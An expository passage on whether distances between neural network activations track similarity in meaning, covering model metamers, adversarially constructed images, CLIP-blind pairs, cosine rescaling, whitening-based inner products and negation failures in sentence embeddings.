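Some loss of information is unavoidable. CaffeNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix J has 4,096 rows, and for any picture there are at least 150,491 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels has no first-order effect on the activations. People lose information too. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli *metamers* if a person can't tell them apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the visual system. The important question is whether a network ignores the same differences that people do.

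Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this by starting from random noise instead of a photograph. They adjusted the noise until its activations A′ at one layer matched a photograph's activations A, measuring the error as

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The pixels could change by any amount. The researchers kept a picture only if its activations at the chosen layer matched the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired photographs matched each other, and if the network put the picture and the photograph in the same category. Each of these *model metamers* therefore has nearly the same activations as its photograph from that layer onward.

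Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had recognised 89% of natural photographs, and participants in the online experiments did at least as well. For most networks, people could recognise metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. The results for later layers depended on the type of network:

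| Type of network | How well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Ten standard networks, five of them trained on larger datasets | Worse with depth, near chance at the last layers |
| Four networks trained without labels | Some better at middle layers, all approaching chance at the last |
| Networks trained on pictures with altered textures | No better than standard networks |
| AlexNet modified to reduce sampling errors between layers | Much better at middle layers, little change at the last |
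| Networks trained to resist adversarial changes | Clearly better, but still below natural photographs at late layers |

Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. For two speech-recognition networks, late-layer metamers of spoken words similarly sounded like noise to listeners.

When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks trained on the same task usually couldn't either. This suggests that each network ignores its own particular set of differences. If the metamers differed from the original pictures only in details that must be ignored to recognise objects, the other networks should have recognised them too.

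The test is harsh in that a search starting from noise doesn't sample evenly from all the pictures that share a photograph's activations, and may stop at a noisy one even when more natural matches exist. Adding a preference for smooth pictures made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than those from adversarially trained networks. But a noisy match at a tiny distance is a counterexample to the distance claim however the search found it.

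### A few hundred dots on a white canvas

These results aren't limited to old classifiers. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent kinds of image encoder, networks whose main output is a vector used for search and comparison. They tested OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, which learns to place pictures close to their captions in a shared space, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone.

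The method needs only the similarity score, not the network's weights. It starts with a white canvas and repeatedly changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel, keeping the change if the cosine similarity to a chosen target goes up. After 50,000 attempts, the canvas has a few hundred coloured dots and no recognisable object.

For OpenCLIP, the target was the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". The dotted canvases had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the target, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the named object and 0.18 for a blank canvas. Out of 1,000 phrases, the intended one was the closest match 94% of the time. These figures compare pictures with text, so the DINOv3 result is more relevant to how close pictures are to each other. For DINOv3, the target was the average vector of 50 photographs of one category. The dotted canvases had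 an average similarity of 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 of real photographs, and the intended category was the closest match 86% of the time. About 440 of the 150,528 colour values had changed for OpenCLIP, and about 920 for DINOv3.

The dots don't seem to work as a faint sketch of the object. When Gupta and colleagues blended a dotted canvas with a real photograph of its target, the similarity often dropped below that of either picture alone before rising again.

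### Training against small changes

Engineers can change a network's training to make such matches harder to find. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) began by confirming the problem in ResNet-50. They altered one randomly chosen photograph to match another's activations in the layer just before the output, this time with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The altered photograph still tended to look almost identical to the original.

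They then trained a ResNet-50 by *adversarial training*, which chooses the weights θ to minimise

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is for a photograph x with the label y, and E is the average over the training data. For each photograph, an algorithm looks for the small change δ that increases the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer for the changed photograph. Standard training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

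In the adversarially trained network, the same matching search produced pictures that resembled the target, whether it began from a photograph or from noise, and even when the target's category was absent from the training data. Engstrom and colleagues also tried to match the target while staying close to the starting photograph. They nearly always succeeded with the standard network, but with the adversarially trained one they couldn't get a close match until they allowed changes much larger than the ε used in training.

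The formula explains part of this. The network decides between two categories by the sign of w·h(x) + b, where w is the difference between the two categories' weights. A small change δ moves this score by about w·Jδ, and by at most ε‖Jᵀw‖ if the length of δ is limited to ε. Adversarial training penalizes large values of this quantity, so the network has to rely on features that only a large change to the picture can alter. The search must then produce those features to reach the dog's activations, and the picture starts to look like a dog.

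That argument covers only changes up to ε, and only the directions in activation space that the classifier uses. Engstrom and colleagues found that the effect extends far beyond these limits, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. Their evidence that the matched pictures looked right was a set of examples, without ratings from people.

Feather and colleagues later tested how well people could recognise metamers. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every version they tried, while training on random changes of the same size didn't help. But late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs in every case. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). Two versions of AlexNet with other modifications were about equally hard to attack,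 yet one had far more recognisable metamers than the other. So it's still unclear which part of adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable.

The repair makes pictures that look different less likely to be close together, but it doesn't require pictures that look alike to be close. A dog indoors could still be far from the same breed outdoors. The training also protects only against the kind of change that the engineers choose, and it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs.

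### Ordinary photographs that CLIP places together

Every picture so far came from an algorithm that searched for failures. Such a picture is very unlikely to turn up by chance among someone's holiday photographs, and on ordinary photographs and common distortions the distances agree fairly well with people's judgments of similarity. The constructed pictures show that the distance claim does not hold for all possible inputs, and they matter in practice wherever someone may want to deceive the system, but they are weak evidence about the photographs people normally take.

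The best-known examples of different pictures with nearly the same CLIP activations are the *CLIP-blind pairs* that Tong and colleagues (2024) collected in *Eyes Wide Shut*. They searched two large photo collections for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3. They inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The final set has 150 pairs and 300 questions. The differences fell into nine types, including direction, number, colour, viewpoint and text in the picture.

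People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers also put the questions to chatbots that accept pictures, many of which used CLIP as their image encoder, and gave credit for a pair only if both answers were right. Guessing would score 25%, and every chatbot except GPT-4V and Gemini scored lower. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets every pair wrong, so it scores below chance. We'd expect this if the two pictures reach the model as nearly the same vector. These tests date from late 2023, so the scores don't show how well current chatbots would do.

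Tong and colleagues then tested later encoders trained the same way as CLIP. They checked whether each encoder could match two pictures with two short descriptions, using 15 pairs for each type of difference. ImageNet accuracy here means accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14) | 0.43 billion | 75.5% | 19.3% |
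| MetaCLIP (ViT-H-14) | 0.99 billion | 80.6% | 25.2% |
| EVA02 (ViT-bigE-14+) | 5.04 billion | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| SigLIP (ViT-SO-14) | 0.88 billion | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN (ViT-H-14) | 0.99 billion | 83.4% | 39.3% |

The largest encoder came third, so size alone doesn't determine performance. The newer encoders improved mainly on colour and on the state of objects. None matched more than 4 of the 15 pairs that tested text in the picture. The comparison probably favours the newer encoders, because the researchers drew most of the material from pairs on which OpenAI's CLIP fails.

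A chatbot called LLaVA scored 5.5% on the original pairs. Mixing in DINOv2's activations raised its score to 18.7% when DINOv2 supplied three quarters of the mixture, but LLaVA became worse at following instructions. Alternating activations from the two encoders raised the score to 16.7% without making LLaVA worse at following instructions.

How much these pairs count against the distance claim depends on what we mean by "similar". Two photographs of the same kind of dog facing opposite ways are alike in most respects, and a caption would rarely mention the direction, so placing them close together is a mistake only if direction matters. CLIP may also still encode the difference. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and a probe could use that gap to tell the two pictures apart.

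The 150 hand-picked pairs also don't show how common the problem is. A million photographs form about 500 billion pairs, so a search can turn up thousands of bad ones even if nearly all the rest are fine. Some researchers have argued that the problem is general, because CLIP's training compares pictures with captions but not with other pictures, which leaves the distances between pictures poorly calibrated. Herzog and Wang (2026) re-examined that argument in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* and found little support for it. In their tests, neither the distribution of cosine similarities nor image retrieval scores were reliable signs of such a problem.

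Adversarial training isn't an obvious remedy for the CLIP-blind pairs, because the two vectors in each pair need to be further apart. It limits how far a small change to the pixels can move a vector, but a photograph of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right already differ in most of their pixels.

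## How the choice of distance measure changes the answer

The search for CLIP-blind pairs used cosine similarity, with one cut-off for CLIP and another for DINOv2. These cut-offs only make sense if training determines the cosine similarities between a network's vectors, and some kinds of training don't. In those cases, two sets of vectors can produce exactly the same predictions but give completely different results for which inputs are similar.

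### Same predictions, different cosines

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a simple kind of recommender system. Such a system might learn one vector for each film and one for each viewer. To predict a viewer's interest in a film, it takes the dot product of their vectors, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results.

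Take two films and two viewers, with two coordinates each. We can multiply the films' first coordinate by 3 and divide the viewers' first coordinate by 3:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Viewer 1 | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Viewer 2 | (1, −1) | (1/3, −1) |
| Viewer 1's predicted interest in A and B | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Viewer 2's predicted interest in A and B | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
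| Cosine similarity of the two films | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cosine similarity of the two viewers | 0 | −0.8 |

The 3 and the 1/3 cancel in every dot product, so no prediction changes. Yet the films went from unrelated to very similar, while the viewers went from unrelated to nearly opposite. If the rows of U are the viewers' vectors and the rows of V are the films', then

U Vᵀ = (U D)(V D⁻¹)ᵀ

for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. In the example, stretching the films' first axis by a factor s gives them a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), so we can get any value between −1 and 1. Euclidean distance isn't safe either. Multiplying the films' second coordinate by 3 instead would move them from 2 apart to 6 apart.

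Whether training settles the matter depends on *regularisation*, a penalty on large values that engineers add to the training objective to reduce overfitting. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. Let X be the table of which viewers watched which films. The system learns matrices A and B, where the rows of XA are the viewers' vectors and the rows of B are the films'. With ‖·‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ for the strength of the penalty, the two are:

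- the product penalty, λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- the vector penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Rescaling leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged, so under the product penalty every rescaled version is an equally good solution, and the cosines depend on which one the training algorithm returns. Rescaling does change the vector penalty. In the film example, it raises the sum of the squared coordinates from 8 to 22.2. No vectors with the same predictions have a sum below 8, and all those with a sum of 8 give the films a cosine of 0. In general, the vector penalty fixes the solution up to a rotation, and rotations don't affect cosines.

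The product penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping parts of the input during training, which is a standard technique. In earlier experiments, models trained with it predicted unseen data better than models trained with the vector penalty. So the more accurate system can be the one whose cosines are less meaningful. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different films a cosine of exactly 0.

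A unique cosine may still measure similarity poorly, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the vector penalty gives the best similarities. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known groups. They plotted the cosines between items after three permitted rescalings and after training with the vector penalty. The four plots looked very different, although the researchers compared them only by eye.

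They suggest training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing viewers by their predicted interest in every film, which no rescaling can change.

### How far this extends to deep networks

Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar problems or worse, but proved nothing about them. For the last step of a language model, however, the argument carries over exactly, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out. The model turns the text so far, x, into a final activation vector h(x). It also has a learned vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary (strictly, each token), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to

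exp(h(x)·γ(y))

If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation vector by the inverse of Aᵀ, their dot products stay the same and so do all the probabilities. Unlike the diagonal matrix in the film example, A can mix the axes as well as stretch them.

Hidden layers have the same freedom in principle. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplying a layer's activation vectors by A and having the rest of the network undo this first. This changes the distances at that layer but not the network's outputs. As with the four statements about Paris and Tokyo, linear separability survives because (A⁻¹)ᵀw can replace a probe's weights w, so the change can invalidate only claims about clusters and distances.

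This argument is about networks that could exist. A real network's starting weights, training algorithm and penalties may all make some arrangements more likely than others, as the vector penalty did. Its design also matters, because many transformers rescale vectors to a standard length before each step. Rotating the vectors doesn't interfere with this, but stretching one axis does, so the rewritten network may need an extra operation that the original design lacks. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee meaningful distances, but a real network's distances may still be meaningful. AlexNet's unadjusted distances, for example, agreed fairly well with people's judgements of damaged patches.

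Researchers also disagree about which rewritings of a representation should count as the same representation. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### What distorts distances in language models

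The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), whose cosine is 0.9. If every vector in a layer shares a large component like this, even unrelated inputs have high cosines. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the vectors of randomly chosen words pointed in similar directions in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

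A few coordinates with very large values can have a similar effect. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates often dominated cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2. Large coordinates can also distort Euclidean distance. If one coordinate ranges from 90 to 110 and the others only from −1 to 1, the distance between two inputs mostly reflects that coordinate.

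The shared direction still appears in language models. Hu and colleagues took the names of 128 entities from the database Wikidata and measured the angles between their last-token vectors in several models. Angles between unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space should be close to 90°, but these were consistently shifted away from 90° at every layer tested. Using more entities barely changed the average angle. Hu and colleagues attribute the shift to a dominant shared direction, though their measurement doesn't show whether that direction is spread over many coordinates or concentrated in a few.

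Word frequency causes a different problem for cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled the word's meaning as the same in both sentences ("avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball") or different ("carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water"). The more often a word appeared in BERT's training text, the lower the cosine similarity between its embeddings in the two sentences, whether or not the meanings matched.

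The researchers then used a cosine cut-off of 0.8, which best separated same from different meanings. For the most frequent tenth of the examples, people had judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% passed the cut-off. In a second dataset, where people rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10, frequent words still had lower cosines after accounting for the ratings.

Zhou and colleagues think the reason is that BERT spreads a frequent word's vectors over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, they collected ten uses and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. This is partly because frequent words tend to have more senses, but frequency still helped predict the radius after they accounted for the number of senses.

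There is no simple correction, since adding frequency to cosine as a predictor of people's ratings raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. BERT dates from 2018 and learned by filling in missing words, so the size of the effect may well differ in current models that predict the next token.

### Centring and whitening

Subtracting the average vector from every vector, known as *centring*, removes a shared component. In the small example, if the layer's average is (0, 0, 3), centring brings the cosine of 0.9 back to 0. Timkey and van Schijndel recommended also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation to deal with large coordinates. Whitening also corrects for correlations between coordinates.

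Whitening has another advantage, which is that it undoes the rescaling in the film example. Suppose we add films at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the original two, so that the four form a square. Stretching the first axis by 3 turns the square into a rectangle, and whitening turns it back. More generally, multiplying every vector by A changes the covariance matrix from Σ to AΣAᵀ. With δ for the difference between two vectors, the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

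(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

and A drops out. The following table shows how each measure responds when the same change is made to every vector and Σ is then recalculated.

| Change to every vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | Same | Same | Same |
| Double the length | Doubles | Same | Same |
| Add a fixed vector | Same | Can change | Same |
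| Stretch one axis | Can change | Can change | Same |

Mahalanobis distance is therefore the same in all of the equivalent networks. That doesn't make it a measure of meaning, because it gives a direction that carries only noise as much influence as one that carries the topic. It also depends on the texts used to estimate Σ. Legal documents and poems would give different distances between the same two sentences.

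### The causal inner product

An *inner product* is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, as the dot product does, and it determines both angles and distances. Park and colleagues propose that the right inner product is one that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by pairs of words that differ in only that respect. For male versus female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Subtracting one word's vector from the other's gives the concept's direction, which should be the same for every pair. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian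 aren't, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

Measuring enough concepts to find this inner product directly would be impractical, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, giving every word the same chance, its value on one concept should tell us nothing about its value on a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French shouldn't help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is about a list of words and not about ordinary text, where French passages might mention men more often. Given enough separable concepts to span the space, it leads to the *causal inner product* of two directions u and v:

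⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This measure is the ordinary dot product of the word vectors after they are whitened using Cov(γ), their covariance matrix over the whole vocabulary.

However, the principle doesn't fully determine the formula. In d dimensions, requiring right angles leaves d numbers free, one for each concept. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1. The numbers control how far apart two words are when they differ in one concept. If "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (0, 1) and "roi" at (1, 0), with language on the first axis and gender on the second, then "queen" and "roi" are equally close to "king". Stretching the gender axis makes "roi" the closer word, and stretching the language axis makes "queen" closer, but the axes stay at right angles either way. So even if we accept the principle, it doesn't determine which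 word is nearest.

The formula is also for word vectors, not activation vectors. Park and colleagues' transformation multiplies word vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so it has to multiply activation vectors by the inverse, Cov(γ)^(1/2), to keep the predictions the same. The squared distance between two texts x and x′ is then

(h(x) − h(x′))ᵀ Cov(γ) (h(x) − h(x′))

This equals the variance, over the vocabulary, of the difference between the scores h(x)·γ(y) and h(x′)·γ(y). If one text gives "king" a score of 5 and "queen" a score of 2, and another gives them 4 and 1, both differences are 1. If the vocabulary contained only those two words, the distance would be zero, and the texts would lead to identical predictions. For texts, this geometry measures how differently the model scores the next word, and it counts rare words as much as likely ones.

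*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online reply to this paper and its follow-up, objects that whitening puts nearly everything at right angles. Its tests used the method and code of the follow-up, which studied categories and hierarchies of concepts in the model Gemma-2B. Words for joy were nearly at right angles to words for sadness, although we'd expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave the same pattern as real categories. Real categories also gave this pattern when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors.

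The explanation is mostly that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.022 when d is 2,048. Whitening removes correlations that would otherwise keep the vectors from being nearly perpendicular. Finding separable concepts at right angles after whitening is therefore very weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, although this objection doesn't refute Park and colleagues' theorems.

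Departures from a right angle are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening alone can produce near-right angles, so they looked at the exceptions. They estimated a direction for each of the 28 possible pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were almost at right angles, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Within the Germanic and Romance families, more closely related languages were also nearer to each other.

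Random vectors wouldn't produce that pattern, so it is evidence for the whitened geometry. But related languages often spell the same word similarly, and the directions came from single-token words, so the closeness may reflect spelling as much as meaning.

### The atomic inner product

Hu and colleagues propose a similar inner product for hidden layers. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few basic vectors, called *atoms*, taken from a fixed set. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix D, the *atomic inner product* of u and v is

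⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ (D Dᵀ)⁻¹ v

This puts all the atoms at right angles to one another and assumes they have the same length. Hu and colleagues argue that there is no reason to treat one atom differently from another, so symmetry determines what Park and colleagues had to choose. If there are more atoms than dimensions, they can only be approximately at right angles.

The researchers tested the idea without first finding the atoms, by replacing D Dᵀ with the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activation vectors k from Wikipedia text. The two matrices match, up to a constant factor, if all atoms contribute equally on average and different atoms' contributions are uncorrelated. With this replacement, the calculation is whitening without centring, which shrinks the shared direction instead of removing it.

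Under this inner product, the angles between the 128 entities moved close to 90° across the models and layers tested. This would happen almost regardless of what the vectors represent. If u and v are independent draws from the same data used to compute the matrix, their average inner product is at most 1, while a vector's average inner product with itself equals the number of dimensions, often several thousand. The typical cosine must therefore be close to 0.

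The pairs that remained similar are better evidence. Hu and colleagues report that most of them were related in meaning, so the correction removed the shared direction without separating related entities. They didn't compare the new similarities with people's judgments, so it is unclear whether the atomic inner product tracks meaning better than simple centring.

### When distance tracks the next-token prediction

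A network's own predictions provide a test that doesn't require human judgments. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested whether texts with nearby activation vectors lead to similar next-token predictions. They used sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For every pair of passages, they computed the Euclidean distance and the angle between the activation vectors at each layer, and compared these with the *symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two predictions, which is 0 when their probabilities match and grows as they differ.

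Every passage ended with a full stop, so the researchers could measure either at the same token each time or at one that varied, the fourth from the end. The choice made a large difference:

| Token | Euclidean distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Always a full stop | Tracks predictions increasingly well with depth | Tracks predictions increasingly well with depth |
| Varies between passages | Unrelated or negatively related, even in late layers | Unrelated in early layers, tracks predictions in late ones |

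When the researchers shuffled the words in each passage, the angles at the varying token no longer tracked predictions consistently.

Euclidean distance and angle can only disagree like this if the vectors have different lengths. The relation between them is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle. Two vectors of lengths 10 and 20 that point the same way are 10 apart. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 30° are only 5.2 apart. At the model's last step, direction determines how the possible next words rank, and length affects only how strongly the model favours the top ones. The first two vectors therefore rank the words identically, even though the second two are closer together. With varying tokens, much of the difference in length seems to reflect which token it is and what came before, with little bearing on what comes next.

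Haim and McNamee also changed the vectors to test whether the models' predictions would change too. They gave the models prompts such as "Four months from May is", and turned the last token's vector towards the average direction for a different answer while keeping its length the same. In roughly the last third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards the new month. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer. The results were the same for days of the week and hours on a clock.

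In earlier layers, moving the starting month's whole vector towards another month's changed the answer, but changing only its direction mostly didn't. So no single measure is best for a whole network. For late layers and mixed tokens, the results are good evidence for using angles instead of Euclidean distance, at least in models of about this size. The choice matters much less at a fixed token such as the full stop.

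Inputs with different meanings can still lead a model to similar predictions. For example, "The opposite of left is" and "You were wrong and I was" could both lead a model to expect "right". Their last-token vectors may be close in the late layers for that reason alone.

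## Translations, negations, years and colours in language models

A model's next-word prediction is only a stand-in for meaning, but for some inputs we know how the meanings are related before we measure anything. If distance reflects similarity in meaning, a sentence should lie close to its translation, which means the same thing, and closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, which contradicts it. Years should lie in order, with 1950 between 1940 and 1960.

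### Translations

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models have a shared part of activation space, mainly in the middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together whatever their form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. They compared 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations.

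The researchers tested Llama-2 and Llama-3, which learned mostly from English text, Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM, which had a more balanced mix of languages. They followed each sentence with "This represents", or the Chinese equivalent, and took the last token's vector at every layer. If E is an English sentence, C its translation and C′ an unrelated Chinese sentence, the hypothesis predicts that

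cos(E, C) > cos(E, C′)

The comparison with C′ is necessary because even unrelated inputs can have high cosines in language models. Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average cosine of unrelated pairs at the same layer. Translations had higher cosines than unrelated pairs, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true in BLOOM.

Since English and Chinese sentences share almost no words, this is good evidence that meaning affects the distances. It doesn't show that meaning affects them more than language does, because C and C′ are both Chinese and the test never compares C with another English sentence. We can see the problem by taking the four statements about Paris and Tokyo and relabelling the topic axis as language and the truth axis as meaning. Each sentence is then slightly closer to its translation (20) than to the other foreign sentence (20.1), as the hypothesis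 predicts. But it is closest to the sentence in its own language with a different meaning (2).

Wu and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's last step to a vector from an earlier layer to get probabilities for the next word. They gave Llama-3 1,000 passages of Chinese. Between about layer 17 and layer 31, the English translation of the next word had a higher probability than the Chinese word itself. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern with English text, and in BLOOM no language clearly dominated the middle layers. The logit lens compares activation vectors with word vectors, so these results don't measure how far apart two inputs are.

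### Sums, sentence structure, pictures and code

Inputs can also share a meaning without matching word for word. Wu and colleagues compared arithmetic written in digits, such as "5+3", with arithmetic written in English words. "Five plus three" was very close to "5+3", which we'd expect if a model gives "5" and "five" similar vectors from the start. More interestingly, "two plus six" was also closer to "5+3" than expressions with other values were.

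That doesn't necessarily mean the model computed the value. About three quarters of the expressions were sums in which the second number had one digit. If two such sums have the same total, their first numbers are at most 8 apart, but if their totals differ, their first numbers can be much further apart. Similar first numbers could therefore explain part of the effect.

A test of sentence structure used a stricter control. The researchers paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal descriptions that list the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. A sentence and its description share many words, so for 2,233 sentences they also swapped the two names in the description, which kept the same words but had Evelyn selling the cake to Eleanor. Sentences were still closer to the correct description, even after the researchers shuffled the order of its parts. But BLOOM did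 little better than chance.

Pictures and sounds gave similar results. In LLaVA and Chameleon, which take pictures and text, photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions. In SALMONN, which takes audio and text, sound clips were closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking". None of these models is trained by directly matching the vectors of different kinds of input, although LLaVA gets its picture features from CLIP, which was trained that way.

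The evidence is weakest for code. Wu and colleagues found that a function and its English description often matched too loosely to produce similar vectors. They instead applied the logit lens to Llama-2's middle layers, where, at commas in Python lists, the word "and" got a higher probability than the next item in the list. This suggests that the model processes code partly in terms of English words, but it isn't evidence that code lies close to English text with the same meaning.

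### Steering one kind of input with another

These similarities could be a by-product of training with no effect on what a model writes. To test this, Wu and colleagues used English words to change the model's activations and looked at the output. The percentages below are the highest success rates across the strengths or layers they tried.

| Input | Change to the activations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
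| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | Shifted the tone of the continuation, about as well as Spanish or Chinese words did |
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Move from "three" towards "two" before the last number | Over 90% became sums such as "4=1+2+1" |
| range(end) in Python | Add the difference between "start" and "end" | Up to 67% became range(0, end) |
| A picture with two colours | Replace the vectors for one colour, using English colour names | Over 80% of answers named the new colour and the unchanged one |
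| Mammal sounds | Move from the animal's name towards a non-mammal's | The model became less likely to answer that the animal was a mammal |

The sums are especially convincing because the model repeated the number the researchers had added and also wrote a further "+1" to make the sum correct. The two-colour pictures rule out a general bias towards the new colour's name, which is another simple explanation, because such a bias would have changed the answer for both colours.

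So the models use some of the same directions for different kinds of input. But adding a vector works whenever the direction is shared, however far apart the inputs are. In the relabelled Paris and Tokyo example, the step from one meaning to the other is the same in both languages, so a vector computed in English would also work in Chinese, even though the two languages are 20 units apart. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence for shared information than for the claim that inputs with similar meaning are close together.

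### A sentence and its negation

Negation is a harder test because a sentence and its negation are about the same thing and use nearly the same words. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. In one example, people rated the similarity of the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. In eight of nine models, the first headline had a higher cosine with its negation than with this paraphrase, and in the ninth the two cosines were equal.

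For a larger test, Cao used the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether the models placed the negation or the second sentence closer to the original. On pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the models placed the second sentence closer 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. On pairs rated below 0.2, the negation was closer 99% of the time.

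The last result may be reasonable, since it is not obvious that a sentence should be closer to an unrelated sentence than to its negation. But in more than a fifth of the closest pairs, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a sentence that people considered almost equivalent.

A second dataset, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with opposites, so "not hot" has to match "cold". The model has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates.

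| Model | Polar bear paraphrase | Polar bear negation | Paraphrase closer than negation | Right choice out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 | 79% | 47% |
| e5-large | 0.93 | 0.96 | 77% | 61% |
| bge-large | 0.89 | 0.94 | 80% | 65% |
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.89 | 0.93 | 84% | 66% |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 76% | 69% |
| Guessing | | | 50% | 33% |

Two older sentence-embedding models averaged 33% on SemAntoNeg, no better than guessing, so the newer ones have improved. Building the embedding model from a large language model didn't reliably help. Of three such models, one scored 82% and the other two 55% and 59%.

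These failures are easy to miss because the same eight models do well on the usual test, the STS Benchmark, where their cosines had an average correlation of 0.87 with people's similarity ratings. As Cao points out, the rating scale is mainly about topic. Sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning get 0.2, and roughly equivalent sentences that differ in something important get 0.6. A model can therefore agree closely with these ratings without separating statements from their denials.

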